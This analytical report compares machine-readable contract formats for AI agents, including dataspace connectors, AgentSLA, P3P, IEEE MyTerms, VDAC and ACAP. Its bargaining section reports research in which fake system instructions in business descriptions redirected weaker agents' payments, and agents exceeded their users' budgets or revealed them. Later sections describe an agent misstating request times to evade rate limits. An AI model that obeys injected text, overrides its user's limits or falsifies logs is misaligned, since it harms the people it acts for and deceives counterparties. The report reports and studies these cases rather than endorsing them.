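Connectors do most of their checking before any data moves. Dataspace Builder, a guide to setting up dataspaces, describes the usual sequence. The provider's connector requests proof of the consumer's attributes, such as being a certified supplier. The consumer's side presents digital credentials, and the provider verifies them cryptographically and compares them with its policies. If they satisfy the policies, the two sides conclude the agreement.

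How thoroughly contract terms are checked depends on the software behind the connector. dataLOFT's RUN-DSP connector queries a separate contract service at every change of state to determine whether to continue. The reference version of that service applies no policy logic and accepts everything. It is a placeholder for developers to replace, but a company that left it in place could reach the FINALIZED state without any software having evaluated the terms.

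After the agreement, the provider's connector can refuse to start a transfer, or suspend or end one in progress. IDSA specifies how connectors control a transfer but leaves the movement of the data itself to other protocols. These controls can prevent use of a live feed after the permission runs out, because the provider can stop sending that day, but they don't affect data that has already arrived. By 30 July the memory is on the host's disks and probably in its backups. The firm's connector can send a reminder, and the host can reply that it has deleted everything, but proving this would require evidence from inside the host's machines.

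Dataspace Builder calls the agreement "a machine-enforceable record". This is accurate for access but overstates how well the agreement can enforce limits on retention. Those limits are particularly hard to enforce for a hosted agent, because the host needs the agent's memory all day to provide the service. A company that buys a price list, by contrast, can receive it in small pieces and lose access at any time.

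### Who uses the Dataspace Protocol

The Dataspace Protocol has spread further outside research than WS-Agreement did. Cofinity-X's *Contract Negotiations*, a page in the user guide of a data-sharing service for the car industry, explains how customers can search their negotiations and see which have started, terminated or reached a final agreement. NATO's *Contract Agreement Message* lists as mandatory, in the alliance's profile for data spaces, the message that carries the complete agreement. Both sources suggest real products and requirements, but neither gives a number of contracts.

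The protocol is also being made into an international standard. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group (EDWG) advances two open protocols* (2025) announced a finished version and its submission to ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. The German standards body DIN dates the resulting draft to February 2026 in its record *ISO/IEC DIS 26450* (2026), and IDSA expected publication late that year. The Eclipse Foundation also contributes to European standards that support the EU Data Act.

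Part of the difference may be that the Dataspace Protocol settles more in advance. It prescribes the language for the terms as well as the messages, and its members often belong to one industry that can agree on a shared vocabulary. They also have a commercial reason to take part, because a company that won't accept the conditions may not get the data, whereas the bookkeeping firm has no such leverage over its host.

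### Service levels for agents and prices for APIs

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) extends service-level contracts to AI agents. Like WS-Agreement, its format is built around guarantee terms, qualifying conditions and objectives, but it uses JSON, as most agent protocols do. In the paper's example, the delay before an agent's answer begins (time to first token) must average less than one second over its last ten messages.

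The format also has fields for problems that are worse with agents than with ordinary software. An agent may perform differently on two runs of the same task, so each measurement can carry an uncertainty. If the average delay is 0.95 seconds, give or take 0.1, the true figure could be on either side of the limit, and the parties still have to decide whether that counts as a breach. An agent's performance can also change as its context fills up. AgentSLA therefore includes a drift measure, which subtracts the average over one period from the average over the next. If the delay averages 0.8 seconds in one ten-second window and 1.1 in the next, the drift is 0.3 seconds. A contract can limit this drift even when the delay itself is acceptable.

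AgentSLA also goes beyond WS-Agreement on measurement. For each measure, an agreement can name who supplies it and include a confidence value between 0 and 1 and a reputation score like the stars users give software projects. This would let the firm reject uptime figures that come only from the host. A reputation score is weak evidence in a dispute, but naming the measurer in advance at least means that the parties argue over who measures before an outage occurs.

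AgentSLA is a step back on sanctions because its guarantee terms specify neither a penalty nor the party that owes one. Jouneaux and Cabot list creativity and diversity among the qualities of an agent's output but know of no precise way to measure either, and users can't yet add measures of their own. They have discussed the list of qualities with industrial partners but not tested it formally. They acknowledge that agents using Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages between agents, would ignore even a valid AgentSLA file because the protocol doesn't include one.

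Other recent work starts from APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's service. Lane (2026), in *The Business Terms Of An API, Made Machine-Readable*, points out that developers have spent fifteen years making the technical side of APIs readable by programs. OpenAPI lists the operations a program can call, and JSON Schema describes the structure of the data. Commercial terms have lagged behind. After reading providers' pricing pages for much of the year, Lane (2026), in *Your API Plans And Pricing Should Be Machine Readable And Standardized*, reports that almost no provider publishes prices a machine can read. Without knowing the monthly fee, a program couldn't do even the simplest calculation in the sample agreement, a credit of 10% of that fee.

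## MyTerms: letting the weaker party propose the terms

Most companies have little reason to publish machine-readable terms. When a web browser gave them a reason in the 2000s, thousands of websites published terms that were wrong or meaningless.

### When websites described themselves

The format was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002. A website described its data practices in a full policy file. It could also send a compact policy with each cookie, the small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. The compact policy was a row of three- and four-letter codes. TEL, for example, means that the company may phone the visitor to sell something. Microsoft's Internet Explorer compared the codes with the user's privacy settings. By default, it rejected third-party cookies, such as those from advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy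 or with an unsatisfactory one.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used a program to check for invalid, missing and contradictory codes. The program found errors on 11,176 sites, about a third. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 had a compact policy, and 21 of those policies were faulty. Amazon's consisted of a single invented code, AMZN, and Facebook's had been HONK the year before.

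These policies worked for the sites that used them because Internet Explorer looked only for combinations of codes it considered unsatisfactory and ignored any code it didn't recognise, so even a policy with no content passed. About 98% of the faulty policies got their sites' cookies through the default settings, while a site that honestly declared its tracking risked having its cookies blocked. Microsoft's support pages recommended an invalid policy as a fix for a technical problem, and that policy appeared 2,756 times in the sample.

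Another policy, which a blog post had recommended, appeared 4,360 times and contained no formal errors. Leon and colleagues manually checked 30 of the sites using it. Half had no prose privacy policy that they could find, and none of the prose policies on the other sites properly matched the codes. A program can detect a malformed statement much more easily than a false one, so the true error rate was probably well above a third.

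The law was not much of a deterrent. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. That January, Cranor (2002) wrote on a W3C mailing list about a proposed extra code that would let a site pass the browser's filter while disowning its own policy. Cranor said the code basically meant "just kidding" and noted that many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission to treat it as deceptive. By 2010 the Commission had acted against companies over deceptive privacy policies written in prose, but never over a machine-readable one.

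### The individual makes the offer

IEEE, the engineers' association, published IEEE 7012, nicknamed MyTerms, in January (IEEE, 2026). Under this standard, the individual is the first party and proposes privacy terms to a website, an application or an AI agent, instead of being offered them. The individual chooses one or more standard agreements from a list kept by an independent, non-business body, much as a photographer might choose a Creative Commons licence. The organisation then accepts one of them or declines. The standard doesn't cover negotiation over the wording. If the two sides agree, both sign electronically and keep matching records.

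Software does this work on each side. According to ProjectVRM (2025), the research project that MyTerms grew out of, the software can be as simple as a plug-in for the browser and another for the company's server, or it can be an AI agent.

IEEE leaves the choice of protocol open. Curtis (2026) proposes one in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The May version is one person's proposal and expires on 21 November 2026. It gives each agreement a code and illustrates the idea with five levels.

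| Code | What the organisation may do with the data |
|---|---|
| SD-BASE | Deliver the service |
| SD-BASE-A | Also run analytics |
| SD-BASE-AT | Also track the person |
| SD-BASE-ATP | Also build a profile |
| SD-BASE-ATP3 | Also share data with third parties |

Every agreement exists as a prose text and as a JSON file. IEEE wrote the standard for individuals, so suppose that the owner of the bookkeeping firm signs up for the agent personally. An agreement at the strictest level could look like this:

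```
{
  "version": 1,
  "references": ["<link to the SD-BASE text>",
                 "<link to the legal agreement>"],
  "agreementId": "<unique identifier>",
  "created": <time>,
  "ids": ["<the host's identifier>"],
  "permitted": ["service-delivery"],
  "prohibited": ["profiling", "service-analytics",
                 "third-party-analytics",
                 "third-party-sharing", "tracking"],
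  "validRoles": ["entity", "user"]
}
```

Each link under "references" contains the hash of the text it leads to. The roles show whom the terms cover, here the host ("entity") and the owner ("user").

This comes close to the sample agreement's data use clause, at least for the owner's own data. The clients whose invoices the agent reads would have to propose their own terms. The other clauses fit less well. Curtis has fields for permissions and prohibitions but none for obligations, so the host's duty to delete the agent's memory after 30 days could appear only in the prose. There is also no place for a number such as 99.5% or 200 euros. The owner can't add a missing clause, because the agreement has to come from the list.

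### Matching the two sides

In Curtis's protocol, the organisation goes first by publishing a file of the agreements it supports, with each marked as required or not. The individual's software then compares that file with the agreements its user has approved in advance.

If an owner has approved both SD-BASE and SD-BASE-A, and the host requires only SD-BASE but also supports SD-BASE-A, the two sides sign SD-BASE-A under the draft's matching table. The host may then run analytics that it did not require. An owner who had approved only SD-BASE would have got SD-BASE. Oddly, an owner who had approved only SD-BASE-A would also have got SD-BASE. The table therefore gives the least private result to the owner who accepts both agreements, and anyone who prefers strict terms is better off approving only those.

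Suppose the owner has approved only SD-BASE and the host requires SD-BASE-A. The owner's software has to tell the owner that they must sign SD-BASE-A to continue. The owner can sign or leave, the same choice they have with ordinary terms.

MyTerms does improve one thing for the owner, whose software must reject any agreement that comes from a different address than the list it was set up to use. The host can therefore insist on a looser agreement from the list but can't substitute its own 40 pages. How much this protects the owner depends on the loosest agreement on the list. MyData (2026), an organisation that campaigns for people's control over their data, describes MyTerms as designed to prevent surveillance by third parties. Yet SD-BASE-ATP3 permits tracking, profiling and sharing with third parties, and a host could mark it as required.

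### Signatures and records

Curtis defines three levels of attestation, or ways to prove that someone signed. At the first level, the individual ticks a box and the organisation stores the result without a cryptographic signature. If their records later differ, neither has much evidence that its own is correct. At the second, the individual's software signs the JSON file with a secret key. The third adds an audit record containing a digest of the signed agreement, so an outsider can confirm, without learning the terms, that the parties signed it.

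At all three levels the individual has to trust the organisation to keep the agreement, because even the third level's audit covers only the signature. A company can sign SD-BASE and go on tracking people, which is the same weakness P3P had. The legal position is better than under P3P, however. A false P3P policy was a public statement that a regulator might or might not pursue, whereas a company that breaks a signed agreement has broken a promise to a particular person who holds a copy. That person still has to discover the breach, and the loss from being tracked on one website is probably too small to sue over.

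The copy may also be weaker evidence than it appears. IEEE requires both sides to sign, but Curtis's protocol requires the organisation to sign only if the agreement lists its identifier, and listing it is optional. An agreement without the identifier could carry only the individual's signature. Curtis also prefers that users control their own keys, but lets the organisation hold one if the user has formally delegated the power to sign. This could easily become the normal arrangement for hosted agents, because an agent running on the host's machines would probably keep its key there too. The host could then produce the customer's signature by itself.

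### Strength in numbers

Customer Commons, the American nonprofit that coined the name MyTerms, responds to the problem of refusal by arguing that individuals are weak because each of them faces a company alone. Companies deal with customers in bulk, and Customer Commons wants customers to gain the same advantage, on the principle that "scale is leverage". A company loses almost nothing by turning away one person who insists on SD-BASE, but it could lose a good part of its revenue by turning away two million.

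A short list also makes it easier for a company to agree, because its lawyers can study five agreements once but can't study a different document from every customer. Patterson (2010), in *Standardization of Standard-Form Contracts*, makes the related point that when firms in an industry agree on a common contract, this can lower transaction costs and increase competition between them. If every host used the same few codes, a customer's software could easily find the cheapest host that accepts SD-BASE.

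There are also commercial arguments for MyTerms. In TechSpot's *"MyTerms" draft standard wants to fix what Do Not Track couldn't*, Doc Searls, who chaired the IEEE working group, gives the example of NoStalking, an agreement that forbids tracking but lets the site show advertisements. Welsch (2026), in *Your AI Agent Just Agreed to Something. Did You?*, argues that customers who trust an agreement will tell a company more than it could learn by watching them. This seems plausible for a financial adviser, but less so for a business whose income depends on tracking people who would never volunteer the information.

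The comparison with Creative Commons also has limits. A photographer who picks a licence already has the photograph that other people want, whereas a person who proposes SD-BASE wants something the company has and can only threaten to go without it. People therefore gain bargaining power only if many of them make the same threat at once, and the first to do so must put up with refusals until enough others join them.

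So far there is little sign of companies accepting customers' terms, and none of the announcements described here names a company that has. Speakers from the software company Inrupt, the identity company Yoti and Consumer Reports appeared at the standard's launch in London in January, but this doesn't show that their organisations have adopted it. In May the MyTerms Alliance was still hoping to meet "potential deployers", according to CPDP's *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*, the programme entry for a conference workshop. Curtis asked the IETF for a one-hour session on the protocol and named two working implementations, MyKey and FedID, but the IETF had declined the request by July. In August MyData reported that developers had built agents for individuals and planned to bring them to market in the last quarter of 2026.

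MyData is hoping partly for legislation. Article 88b of the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus began as a plan to give people one standard way to express their privacy preferences online. A legal duty to respect such signals would help individuals more than collective pressure would, because a site could no longer simply reply that it requires looser terms. By August, however, the article was in danger of being dropped.

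### Would free bargaining be better?

A list can't contain every term that somebody might need. The bookkeeping firm may care a lot about uptime in the week before tax returns are due and hardly at all in August, and a capable agent could ask for terms that reflect this. AI agents also make bargaining cheap enough for a contract worth 50 euros a month. But the host will also have an agent, and probably a better one.

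Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured what a weaker agent costs its user. Nine language models negotiated the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation. Both sides received the retail price. Only the seller received the estimated wholesale cost, and only the buyer received its budget, which ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

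To measure the disadvantage, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that several pairings had all completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bought from itself, while weak sellers received 7% to 14% less.

On a hosting fee of 50 euros a month, a 2% disadvantage is 1 euro, which the firm would hardly notice. It should probably worry more about the price of the bookkeeping it sells, since a larger client with a better agent might push that down by several times as much. The experiment covered only prices, though, and a firm that gives up its right to export the agent's memory won't see that loss on an invoice.

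Some agents also ignored their instructions and accepted deals above the buyer's budget. The smaller Qwen model did this in almost 12% of cases, and even OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, did it in 2.7%. A checkpoint like the one that enforces the sample's spending cap would block these purchases. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard, which a checkpoint wouldn't prevent. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. A cap of 200 euros is a useful limit on an agent, but a seller that learns of it can try to charge the full 200 euros.

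Bargaining can go wrong before anyone discusses a price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. When the customers' agents started from the three best matches, the better models came close to the best possible result for their customers. The businesses' agents had supplied details that were not in any price list, such as whether a restaurant had parking.

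But the customers' agents rarely compared offers. In a test with three identical businesses, they accepted the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being last. A large host can answer within milliseconds, so this bias would tend to favour the large host over a smaller one with better terms.

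The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards or fake system instructions telling agents to avoid competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Fake instructions often got weaker models, including GPT-4o, to send every payment to the manipulative business. A fixed list offers some protection because a code such as SD-BASE can't contain persuasive text. All these models are now old, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes, but that helps the weaker party only if it can afford a current model.

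Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people who, unlike simulated customers, could report whether they felt cheated. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each. The agents bargained in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in the market whose trades were actually carried out, and the agents there agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

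Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

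The participants mostly didn't notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so a market of companies might produce larger gaps and more suspicion. Even so, a weaker party that doesn't know it is losing has no reason to complain, switch agents or ask for help.

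None of these experiments compared bargaining with a standard list, so they don't show which is better. They suggest that free bargaining suits terms whose value the weaker party can see, such as price. A list seems safer for privacy, deletion and exit, provided its worst option is tolerable or a statute such as the EU Data Act rules out the worst terms. Some limited bargaining could also remain, as in Jovancevic's VDAC, which allows one revision before the parties must sign or walk away.

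## The Verifiable Data Access Contract: signed terms and matching logs

Under VDAC, the two sides can bargain a little over the terms before both sign. VDAC differs from the earlier formats mainly in that both sides then log every request made under the contract and can compare their logs without sending them to each other.

VDAC is one person's proposal and has no status as a standard. Srecko Jovancevic, who coordinates IT support at Serbia's association of towns and municipalities, published version 03 on 5 August 2026 and version 04 on 28 August. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and version 04 expires on 28 February 2027. In March, Jovancevic had used an IETF mailing list to present a companion protocol for identifying agents. Dürst (2026) replied that it seemed to overlap with an existing IETF group's work on authenticating bots. Neither version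 of VDAC names a website that uses it.

The draft is for agents that visit a website, so this section changes the sample agreement slightly. The bookkeeping agent now runs on the firm's own computer and fetches invoices from the host's online archive.

### From an offer to a signed contract

The host begins by publishing an offer, a signed JSON file at a fixed address on its website. With the sample's request limit, the offer could look like this:

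```
{
  "offer_id": "invoice-archive-2027",
  "site": {"domain": "host.example",
           "pubkey": "<host's public key>"},
  "valid_from":  1798761600,
  "valid_until": 1830297600,
  "terms": {
    "scope":      ["/invoices/*"],
    "exclusions": ["/invoices/other-clients/*"],
    "rate_limit": {
      "window_seconds": 86400,
      "requests_per_window": 5000,
      "burst_allowance": 0,
      "max_concurrent_connections": 4
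    },
    "obligations": ["bookkeeping_only"]
  },
  "offer_sig": "<host's signature>"
}
```

The two long numbers are the starts of 2027 and 2028, in seconds since 1970. The agent may fetch any address in the scope unless an exclusion covers it. The limit is 5,000 requests in 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours. This isn't quite the sample's calendar day, because the format has no field for when the window starts. If the host counts over any 24 hours, an agent that sends 4,000 requests on Monday evening and 4,000 on Tuesday morning breaks the limit, even though it would comply with the sample's calendar-day limit. The burst allowance is also unclear. Jovancevic gives an example with 120 requests a minute and an allowance of 15, but doesn't specify whether the ceiling is then 120 or 135. Setting the allowance to 0 avoids the ambiguity.

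The sample's other clauses fit less well. Both sides sign the contract, but its machine-readable terms restrict only the agent. The "obligations" field lists the agent's duties, and there is no equivalent field for the host. The host's promises on uptime, deletion and exit would have to go into a separate prose document. The offer can include a link to that document and its hash, and if the two no longer match, the agent has to treat the terms as unavailable. Payments are outside the draft's scope.

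The agent can accept the offer or send back a revision, a changed copy signed with the agent's key. Version 03 allows each side one revision, so if the firm wants 8,000 requests a day and the host answers with 6,000, the agent has to accept 6,000 or leave. Any agreement ends with an offer from the host and an acceptance from the agent. Version 04 keeps one revision as the default but lets a deployment set a higher, finite limit. Jovancevic rules out unlimited rounds because each side would have to keep track of unfinished exchanges, and an attacker could start thousands of them.

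An agent can also start the process by publishing a letter of intent that describes which pages it will visit and how fast. Earlier versions treated the host's acceptance of this letter as a contract. Version 03 corrected that because the host had not yet stated any terms of its own.

To accept, the agent signs a document containing the offer's hash, its own name and public key, and the times at which it accepted and at which the contract will expire. Either side can then calculate the contract's identifier:

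```
contract_id = SHA-256(offer_hash, agent_id, accepted_at)
```

The formula uses the offer's hash instead of its name, so two offers with the same name and different terms can't produce the same identifier. The host returns the complete contract, which contains the offer, the acceptance, references to any earlier proposals and a signature from each side over all of these. The agent's signature on the contract covers more than the acceptance the agent has already signed, but neither version describes a step in which the agent supplies this second signature.

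The contract may also leave unclear whom it binds. It identifies the agent's side by a key and by the domain name of the "vendor" operating the agent. If the firm rents its agent from a supplier, that domain is presumably the supplier's, and the contract may not name the firm at all.

The agent's signature on each later request has to cover the contract's identifier and hash, so that no one can attach a genuine request to a different contract. *SAIP* (Jovancevic, 2026) sets out the recommended way to sign requests. Its version 10, published the day after VDAC's version 04, has the agent sign its name, the time, a random value called a nonce, the type of request and the address. It omits the contract's identifier and hash, so a developer who followed SAIP exactly would produce signatures that don't meet VDAC's requirement.

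### Four requests, one missing

The agent and the host each write a signed log entry for every request, with the time, the address and the agent's signature on that request. The host adds the status code and the number of bytes it sent, and the agent adds the number of bytes it received and a hash of the response. Suppose the agent makes four requests and the third is missing from the host's log. The signatures here are shortened from 86 characters to three.

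| Time | Signature | Firm's log | Host's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Qm7 | Yes | Yes |
| 09:20 | aF2 | Yes | Yes |
| 10:10 | 9xK | Yes | No |
| 10:40 | Zt4 | Yes | Yes |

To compare the period from 09:00 to 11:00, each side sorts its signatures by byte value, which puts digits before capitals and capitals before lowercase letters. It then joins them, adding a line break (written `\n` below) after each one, and hashes the result.

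```
firm:  SHA-256("9xK\nQm7\nZt4\naF2\n")    4 requests
host:  SHA-256("Qm7\nZt4\naF2\n")         3 requests
```

The two hashes differ, so the programs repeat the calculation over shorter periods.

| Period | Firm's signatures | Host's signatures | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 10:00 | Qm7, aF2 | Qm7, aF2 | Match |
| 10:00 to 11:00 | 9xK, Zt4 | Zt4 | Differ |
| 10:00 to 10:30 | 9xK | None | Differ |
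| 10:30 to 11:00 | Zt4 | Zt4 | Match |

The missing request is 9xK. Comparing the totals, four and three, would have been enough to detect the mismatch here, but if each log had lacked a different request, the totals would have matched and only the hashes would have differed. Even in a full day's logs, the programs can trace a single mismatch to the exact second in at most 17 rounds by halving the period each time.

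A request that appears only in the firm's log has several possible explanations. The connection may have dropped before the request arrived, or the host may have lost or deleted its record. The firm could also have invented the request, because it holds the agent's key and can produce a signature without sending anything. If a validly signed request appears only in the host's log, it must have come from the firm or from someone else who had the key, because the host can't forge the agent's signature. The logs are therefore better evidence of what the agent asked for than of what the host received.

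*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, tries to close this gap by having each side sign an acknowledgement of the other's record. A host that had acknowledged 9xK couldn't later claim the request never arrived. Without an acknowledgement, the firm's record would get the label "delivery_unconfirmed", which Mih ranks as the weakest outcome. Other labels cover hosts that received the request but let it lapse, and hosts that refused to sign. The extra messages seem worthwhile for payments but rather burdensome for 5,000 invoice requests a day.

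### How much matching logs prove

When the hashes match, Jovancevic regards the period as "mutually verified". But the comparison uses only the agent's signatures, so the hashes would still match if the host logged sending a 45,000-byte invoice and the agent logged receiving nothing. The summaries the two sides exchange also include total bytes, but the draft has no procedure for resolving a difference between those totals. The logs are poor evidence for the uptime clause because the hashes can match even when a request failed.

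Both logs record the time the agent put on the request, so the two sides' clocks needn't agree, but the agent can choose what time to state. Under SAIP, a server rejects a request only if its stated time is more than 300 seconds away from the server's own. With a limit of 120 requests a minute, an agent could send about 1,200 requests within one minute and spread their stated times over ten. Both logs would show that the agent kept to the limit. The host would notice the burst and could slow the agent down, but VDAC's log entries have no field for the time of arrival, so the host would have to prove the breach from other records of its own. A daily limit is harder to evade this way, because the agent could only move requests to another day if it sent them within five minutes of the boundary.

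An outside auditor with only the logs could see that both contain the same signature, but also couldn't check that it belongs to the address written next to it. Verifying a SAIP signature requires the nonce and the full address, including any search terms. VDAC's log entries don't include the nonce, and Jovancevic requires both sides to remove search terms that could identify the people an agent works for. Adding the nonce to the log would be easy, but keeping those search terms to make the log better evidence could expose the firm's clients.

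All of this concerns requests, and the limits on what happens to the data afterwards are much weaker. The draft includes "no_resell" as an example of an obligation, and the `bookkeeping_only` in the offer above is of the same kind. The software stores these strings but never interprets them. If the agent fetches 500 invoices within its limits and the firm sells the client list, every signature and hash will still match. The firm could also run a second program that visits the archive without mentioning the contract. The host may see those visits as anonymous traffic, but they won't appear in the logs that the two sides compare. The logs also don't contain the agent's reasons for a request, which the Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol is meant to record.

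The draft still helps with the request limit. The host could already count requests and refuse number 5,001 without a contract, but VDAC also gives the host signed requests that the firm can't easily disown. The firm gets a signed copy of the limit, so the host can't quietly lower it to 3,000.

### Violation notices and sanctions

A host that detects a breach can send the agent a violation notice, a signed message that names the contract, the kind of violation, the evidence and the time. Version 03 recommends a scale of five sanctions taken from a companion draft, *Verifiable Identity Claims and Delegation Model (VICDM)* (Jovancevic, 2026), which also sets lighter penalties for agents that report a violation before the host finds it.

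| Violations | Host detects it | Agent reports it first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | No penalty |
| 2 to 3 | Minimal request rate | Warning |
| 4 to 5 | Lower trust class | Minimal request rate |
| 6 to 10 | Host blocks requests | Lower trust class |
| More than 10 | Host terminates the contract | Host blocks requests |

How severe this is depends on what counts as one violation, which the draft doesn't define. An agent that makes 5,011 requests in a day could have committed one violation by exceeding the limit, or 11 violations, one for each request over the limit, which would end its contract. In the companion draft, four violations move an agent into the class for visitors with unverifiable identities, which ranks below the class for anonymous visitors, so the agent might get better treatment by hiding its identity.

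Self-reporting is borrowed from financial regulation, where companies that disclose their own violations often receive smaller penalties. It is only for unintentional violations, such as a counting error that an agent discovers in its own log, but the host can't tell whether a violation was intentional. Jovancevic also recommends that the violation score fall by one point for every 24 hours of good behaviour. An agent could therefore exceed its limit on Monday and report it, comply on Tuesday, and do the same again on Wednesday without ever incurring a penalty.

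Version 04 no longer recommends the scale, though hosts may still apply it as their own policy. The new version adds a contract history. The signed contract never changes, and each later decision, such as lowering the agent's trust class, becomes a new signed entry linked to the one before. The parties may not rewrite or delete earlier entries. An auditor could then see, for example, when the host downgraded an agent and what reason it gave, but the software doesn't check whether the reason was true.

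The notices go only from the host to the firm. If the host blocks requests that the contract allows, the firm has no standard message for complaining and no scale of sanctions. It can end the contract, but that would probably hurt the firm more than the host.

### Ending the contract and keeping the evidence

A contract ends when it expires, when both sides agree to end it, when either side gives signed notice, or after a serious breach, as defined in the contract. There is no minimum notice period, so the host could cut off the firm as soon as it signs the notice. The sample's 14 days' notice and its right to an export would have to be in the linked prose, and the software would still process a termination that ignored them. The new history's entries record when a termination takes effect but not when the host signed it, so they can't show how much notice the firm received.

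Jovancevic advises both sides to keep their logs for at least 90 days. That may be too short for bookkeeping. If an accountant finds a problem in May with a request made on 10 January, both sides may have deleted their entries in April. The parties can agree on a longer period, but the offer has no field for this either, so they would have to record it in another string or line of prose.

The draft has no financial remedy. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), by contrast, makes liability a required part of an agent contract that both parties sign. Jovancevic leaves payment, arbitration and legal enforcement to the parties, on the principle that VDAC supplies only a mechanism for agreements whose content they decide. The draft compares this role to that of a notary, who doesn't judge whether an agreement is fair or pursue a party that breaks it. Leaving enforcement to the parties is a good way to handle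 resale, because no protocol for fetching data can track the data afterwards. Because the parties decide the content, they can also add new kinds of terms without waiting for a new version.

The principle is a weaker answer to the missing protections for the agent, because those protections are also matters of mechanism. A violation notice from the agent to the host would need the same fields with the roles reversed, and a notice period is just a number. The principle also fits poorly with the draft's claim that VDAC answers "whether you honored what was agreed". VDAC can come close to showing this for request limits and permitted addresses, but for `no_resell` it can only show that the agent signed the term.

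Agent Accord (2026), a draft from May, has a similar aim but is much less developed. A website publishes a template of its terms, and a signed receipt records that both sides accepted them. Agent Accord also proposes a public log of receipt hashes, which VDAC lacks. An entry could show an outsider that a receipt existed by a certain date, even if both parties later lost their copies or disagreed about when they signed. The draft doesn't yet define how the parties negotiate or exchange receipts, and there is no working log. The draft also warns against reading it as a complete legal contract.

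## The Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol: recording why an agent thought an act was allowed

The Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol (ACAP) records the agent's reason for each act, which VDAC's logs leave out. Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, an independent researcher, proposed it in April 2026 in the paper *Anumati*. The idea came from a login system Kadaboina had built, where the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The company could prove that people had agreed to the terms, but not that they had read them or kept to them afterwards.

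Kadaboina calls this proof of acceptance. For proof of adherence, the agent would record before each act which clause it considered, what it decided and why. People would never do this for every click, but an agent can easily recheck the terms each time. This matters to the firm because, under a US statute on electronic agents, an agent's contracts can bind the person it acts for even if that person never saw the terms.

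### What agents do with robots.txt

Kadaboina argues that agents already ignore the simplest rules hosts publish, citing a survey in which few agents had a stated commitment to robots.txt. That survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), relied on public documentation and didn't test how any agent behaves, so the missing statements are weak evidence of disobedience. They were missing mainly for business platforms that reach the web through other companies' tools. The request logs that Chen and colleagues collected are better evidence, and they differ sharply between companies.

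The companies' stated policies differ too. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt from the documentation of ChatGPT-User in December 2025. In March 2026 Google documented that fetchers acting on a user's request generally ignore the file, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow it. Google's position is that robots.txt doesn't apply when a person asked for the page. An adherence record would contain that reason every time, which might help a website's owner understand the disagreement but wouldn't settle it.

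### Three records for one clause

ACAP extends two common protocols, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. The bookkeeping agent therefore calls functions that the host offers, such as one that matches invoices to payments. In shortened form, the sample's data use clause could appear in ACAP's three records like this:

```
policy document (the host writes it)
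  id:          claim-data-use
  rule_type:   permission
  action:      use
  asset:       client-data
  constraint:  purpose = bookkeeping

consent record (the agent writes it, once)
  claim_id:    claim-data-use
  understood:  true
  disputed:    false

adherence event (the agent writes it, before each act)
  claim_id:    claim-data-use
  decision:    permit
  reasoning:   "Matching invoices to payments is
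                bookkeeping, which clause 3 allows."
```

The policy document has a version number and a hash, and its clauses use ODRL's vocabulary where it fits. If the host changes what a clause means, it must give the clause a new identifier, so an agent can find the differences between two versions. In version 1.0.0 of Kadaboina's *Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol*, the host can also add a one-line summary of important changes to the manifest. An agent would do better to compare the clauses itself, since a host could describe a new right to read client data as a minor clarification.

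The consent record must have an entry for every clause, so the agent can't skip an inconvenient one unnoticed. Each new consent record links to the one before it.

In an adherence event, the agent can permit the act, deny it or escalate the question. ACAP has two modes for handling these events. In local mode, the host only files the event, and the agent acts on its own decision. In delegated mode, the host evaluates the event, and the agent must wait for permission. Delegated mode gives the host a veto but requires an extra exchange of messages before every act.

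### Disputing one clause

The firm might also help its clients apply for loans, and its agent might be unable to tell whether this counts as bookkeeping. ACAP lets the agent dispute the data use clause, explain why and accept the rest. The host labels each of its functions with the clauses that govern it, and has to refuse any function whose label includes the disputed clause. The result could look like this:

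| Function | Clauses the host has attached | After the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | Spending cap, request limit | Available |
| Check the service's status | Request limit | Available |
| Match invoices to payments | Request limit, data use | Blocked |
| Prepare a loan application | Request limit, data use | Blocked |

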